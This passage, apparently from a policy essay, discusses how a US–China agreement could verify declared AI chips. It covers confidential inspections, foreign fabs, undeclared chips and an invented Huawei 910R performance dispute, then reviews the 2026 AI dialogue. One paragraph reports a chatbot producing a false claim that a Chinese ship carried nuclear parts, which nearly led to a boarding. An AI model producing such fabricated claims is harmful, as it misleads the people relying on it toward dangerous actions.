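The chemical industry offers a closer precedent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, about 100 international inspectors visit commercial plants that make products with peaceful uses. Under the convention's confidentiality rules, they may ask only for the information they need. They sign secrecy agreements that remain in force after they leave the job. A plant may cover equipment unrelated to the convention if it demonstrates compliance in another way. Inspectors can also run their instruments in a "blinded" mode, which shows whether a sample contains any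 of the relevant chemicals but not what else is in it.

A chip exhibition could use a blinded instrument that compares each measurement with the declared figure and reports only whether the difference is within the limit. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, applies a similar principle to monitoring what chips are used for. Its system discloses only what both sides have agreed to, and confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

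Both governments would have to trust the blinded equipment, and a government that received a "no" would want to see the number behind it. A chip's design is also worth more to a rival than most of what an inspector sees in a chemical plant, so the agreement could bar inspectors from working for chip companies for several years afterwards. Baker and colleagues add that spies have reportedly already stolen much of the design of leading chips, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems, though this would probably not reassure Nvidia.

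### Factories in other countries

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind the places where many of the chips come from. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates accelerator packaging. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory they list are South Korean.

The INF Treaty had a similar problem, because some American missiles were in Western Europe. Five countries there signed a separate agreement in December 1987 that let Soviet inspectors in. South Korea might do the same for Chinese inspectors. Taiwan is a much harder case, because Beijing does not recognise its government and Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome Chinese officials at TSMC. Inspectors could instead take their samples when the chips arrived in the United States, but they would lose the early warning that comes from watching the factory.

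### Chips that nobody has declared

Random sampling works only on chips on the list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that held 15 per cent of them and the companies that owned 15.7 million. Hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, had no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

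Tracking new chips from the factory does not cover those already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips becomes unworkable as fewer chips are needed for a violation.

That is a serious weakness for a cap on computing power, but it matters less for a duty to declare new models. A country could hide 5,000 H200s without concealing anything about what an H200 can do. To hide a whole model, it would have to keep every chip of that model away from foreign laboratories and keep every engineer who worked on it silent. A government might manage this for a chip it used only in a few military data centres.

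### An invented dispute over a Huawei chip

Suppose such an agreement is in force and Huawei begins selling an updated 910B, here called the 910R. China reports it as a modification that is 7 per cent faster at 16-bit precision. The United States suspects the increase is at least 10 per cent, which would make the 910R a new type.

An American laboratory buys a 910R and measures 345 trillion operations a second. It believes its program reaches 80 to 90 per cent of the chip's peak, which would put the peak between 383 and 431 trillion. What this proves depends on what the two sides know about the old chip.

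| Information about the 910B | Possible increase in speed |
|---|---|
| Outside estimate: peak of 353 to 399 trillion | −4% to +22% |
| Declared baseline: peak of 376 trillion | +2% to +15% |
| Reference sample: 306 trillion on the same program | +10.5% to +15% |

With only the outside estimate, the Americans can't even be sure that the new chip is faster. The United States had a similar problem in the SS-25 dispute, when it had to estimate the throw-weights of both missiles. A declared baseline removes the uncertainty about the 910B, but China's figure of 7 per cent remains possible.

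The reference sample rules it out. The measured speeds differ by about 13 per cent, and even if each measurement were wrong by 1 per cent in China's favour, the difference would still be 10.5 per cent.

China could reply that the American program suits the 910R better, which the uneven results for the 910B and 910C make plausible. The data sheets would help resolve this, because inspectors can calculate the chip's peak performance from the figures in them. If inspectors find that only the clock has changed, from 1.91 to 2.16 billion cycles a second, the peak has risen by 13 per cent regardless of the software.

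Huawei could then either let China file a full data sheet for a new type or permanently limit the clock to 2.08 billion cycles a second, an increase of just under 9 per cent. Under that limit, the 910R would be a modification rather than a new type, provided that its owners could not remove the limit.

The agreement would have to protect the reference samples as carefully as the declared figures. Each government could keep several sealed chips of every type, along with the software used to test them, and record the fingerprint of each chip's memory delays so that nobody could swap one unnoticed. Alpay and Alpay found that this fingerprint barely changed during six hours of heavy use on a gaming graphics card. They did not test whether it stays the same for years or whether the method works on Huawei's chips.

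Inspectors should pick these samples at random too. A maker might want to supply an unusually fast reference chip so that later models would look like smaller improvements. It would also have a reason to supply a slow one, so that the current model counted for less under a cap.

### What happens to the chips meanwhile

START let a state keep deploying a disputed missile while the two sides argued. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead require the owner to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot establish are complying with it, and inspectors would have to keep checking that the chips stay off. That may suit a suspected secret project to train a dangerous model. It would be excessive for a disagreement over a few per cent of chip speed, and it would allow one government to idle the other's data centres by raising doubts.

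Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly harsh steps. The inspecting side would first ask for an explanation, then look more closely at the suspect chips or buildings, and then request access that the agreement did not normally allow. Only in extreme cases would it demand that the other side turn off some or all of its computing clusters.

One solution is to leave disputed chips running if a government has reported them as a modification, but count them at the highest speed consistent with the evidence. In the invented case, suppose China has already filled its cap and has 100,000 of the 910R, which it counts at 402 trillion operations a second each. The American test result is consistent with a speed as high as 431 trillion. China would have to switch off about 6,700 of the chips, or equivalent computing power elsewhere, until the two sides settled the dispute.

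If the 910R really were only 7 per cent faster, China could prove it by testing the chip against a reference sample, and then switch the others back on. An honest owner would therefore want a quick test. To discourage frivolous complaints, the agreement could require the accusing government to hand over its measurements, and to pay for the test if it was wrong. The higher count could also lapse after 60 days unless a laboratory that both sides had accepted in advance confirmed it. The laboratory would report only the chip's speed, and the two governments would still have to decide whether anyone had broken the agreement.

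### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit or declare chips. Their presidents met in Washington in September 2026 without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House then announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of the AI dialogue. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

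The incident channel was still only a concept in late September, according to Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026). The two sides had not settled who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security, or whether each could set its own threshold for reporting one. START avoided much of this problem by tying its notifications to specific events, such as a missile leaving the factory. The American trade representative had also said that controls on chip exports to China were not on the agenda.

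Huxiu suggests that a near miss prompted the channel. CNN had reported that American military analysts used a chatbot that produced a report with the false statement that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Neither government has publicly connected the near miss to the channel, but a connection would help explain why they chose to discuss incidents rather than hardware.

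After Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two leaders still disagreed on wider rules, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on 19 November, the day the new American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect.

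These announcements don't require either country to report a new accelerator, supply a sample or say how many chips it has. The incident channel could carry such reports, much as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carried reports under START, but the two governments would first have to agree on what to send.
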